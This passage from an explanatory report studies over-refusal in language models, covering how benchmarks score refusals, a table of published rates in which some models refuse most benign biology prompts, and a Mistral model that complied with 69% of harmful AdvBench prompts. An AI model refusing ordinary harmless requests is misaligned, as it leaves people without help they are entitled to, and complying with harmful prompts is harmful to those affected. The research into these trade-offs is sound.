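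Kim and Kim's results partly support this, since their models refused fewer harmless prompts after training on responses without a refusal statement. But those responses only explained what was wrong with the request and didn't offer partial help, so the experiment doesn't test safe completions directly.

A bare refusal is easy to recognize, but partial help is harder to judge because the judge has to notice when a general explanation includes a detail it should have left out. For requests about nerve agents, where a single detail could matter, a developer may reasonably prefer that the model refuse.

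Scoring also has to change. Röttger and colleagues class a response that only offers alternatives as a full refusal. Kim and Kim's judge is stricter. It counts any response to a harmless prompt with a disclaimer or an ethical warning as a refusal, even if the answer follows, so a model trained to help cautiously would score badly.

### Current over-refusal rates

Published rates for fairly recent models range from almost nothing to almost everything:

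| Model | Harmless prompts in the test | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's own benign requests | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | XSTest | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | XSTest, disclaimers count as refusals | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | XSTest, disclaimers count as refusals | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | XSTest, disclaimers count as refusals | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RefusalBench, benign biology | 41.7% |
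| Claude Opus 4.7 | RefusalBench, benign biology | 91.7% |

The two Opus figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They come from different versions of the model, but most of the gap probably reflects the prompts. Anthropic's figure, from its August 2025 system card, covers benign requests in general, while RefusalBench covers biology, a field in which AI companies fear catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's more recent report that Claude Opus 5 had among the fewest needless refusals of any recent model could therefore be accurate even if the model often refuses harmless requests from biologists.

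A model that refuses few harmless prompts may also comply with many harmful ones. The Mistral model in the table complied with 69% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard safety test. On RefusalBench, which includes prompts outside the benign tier, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all prompts and DeepSeek R1 refused none.

Some refusals may come from a separate safety filter rather than the fine-tuned model. Menezes and colleagues used Claude as a judge and found that its online service refused to score any response to two of their six safety prompts, which they attribute to the service's safety layer. If a filter like that causes many of the refusals in biology, changing the weights on training prompts won't reduce them. A developer can check by rerunning the same harmless prompts with the filter off.
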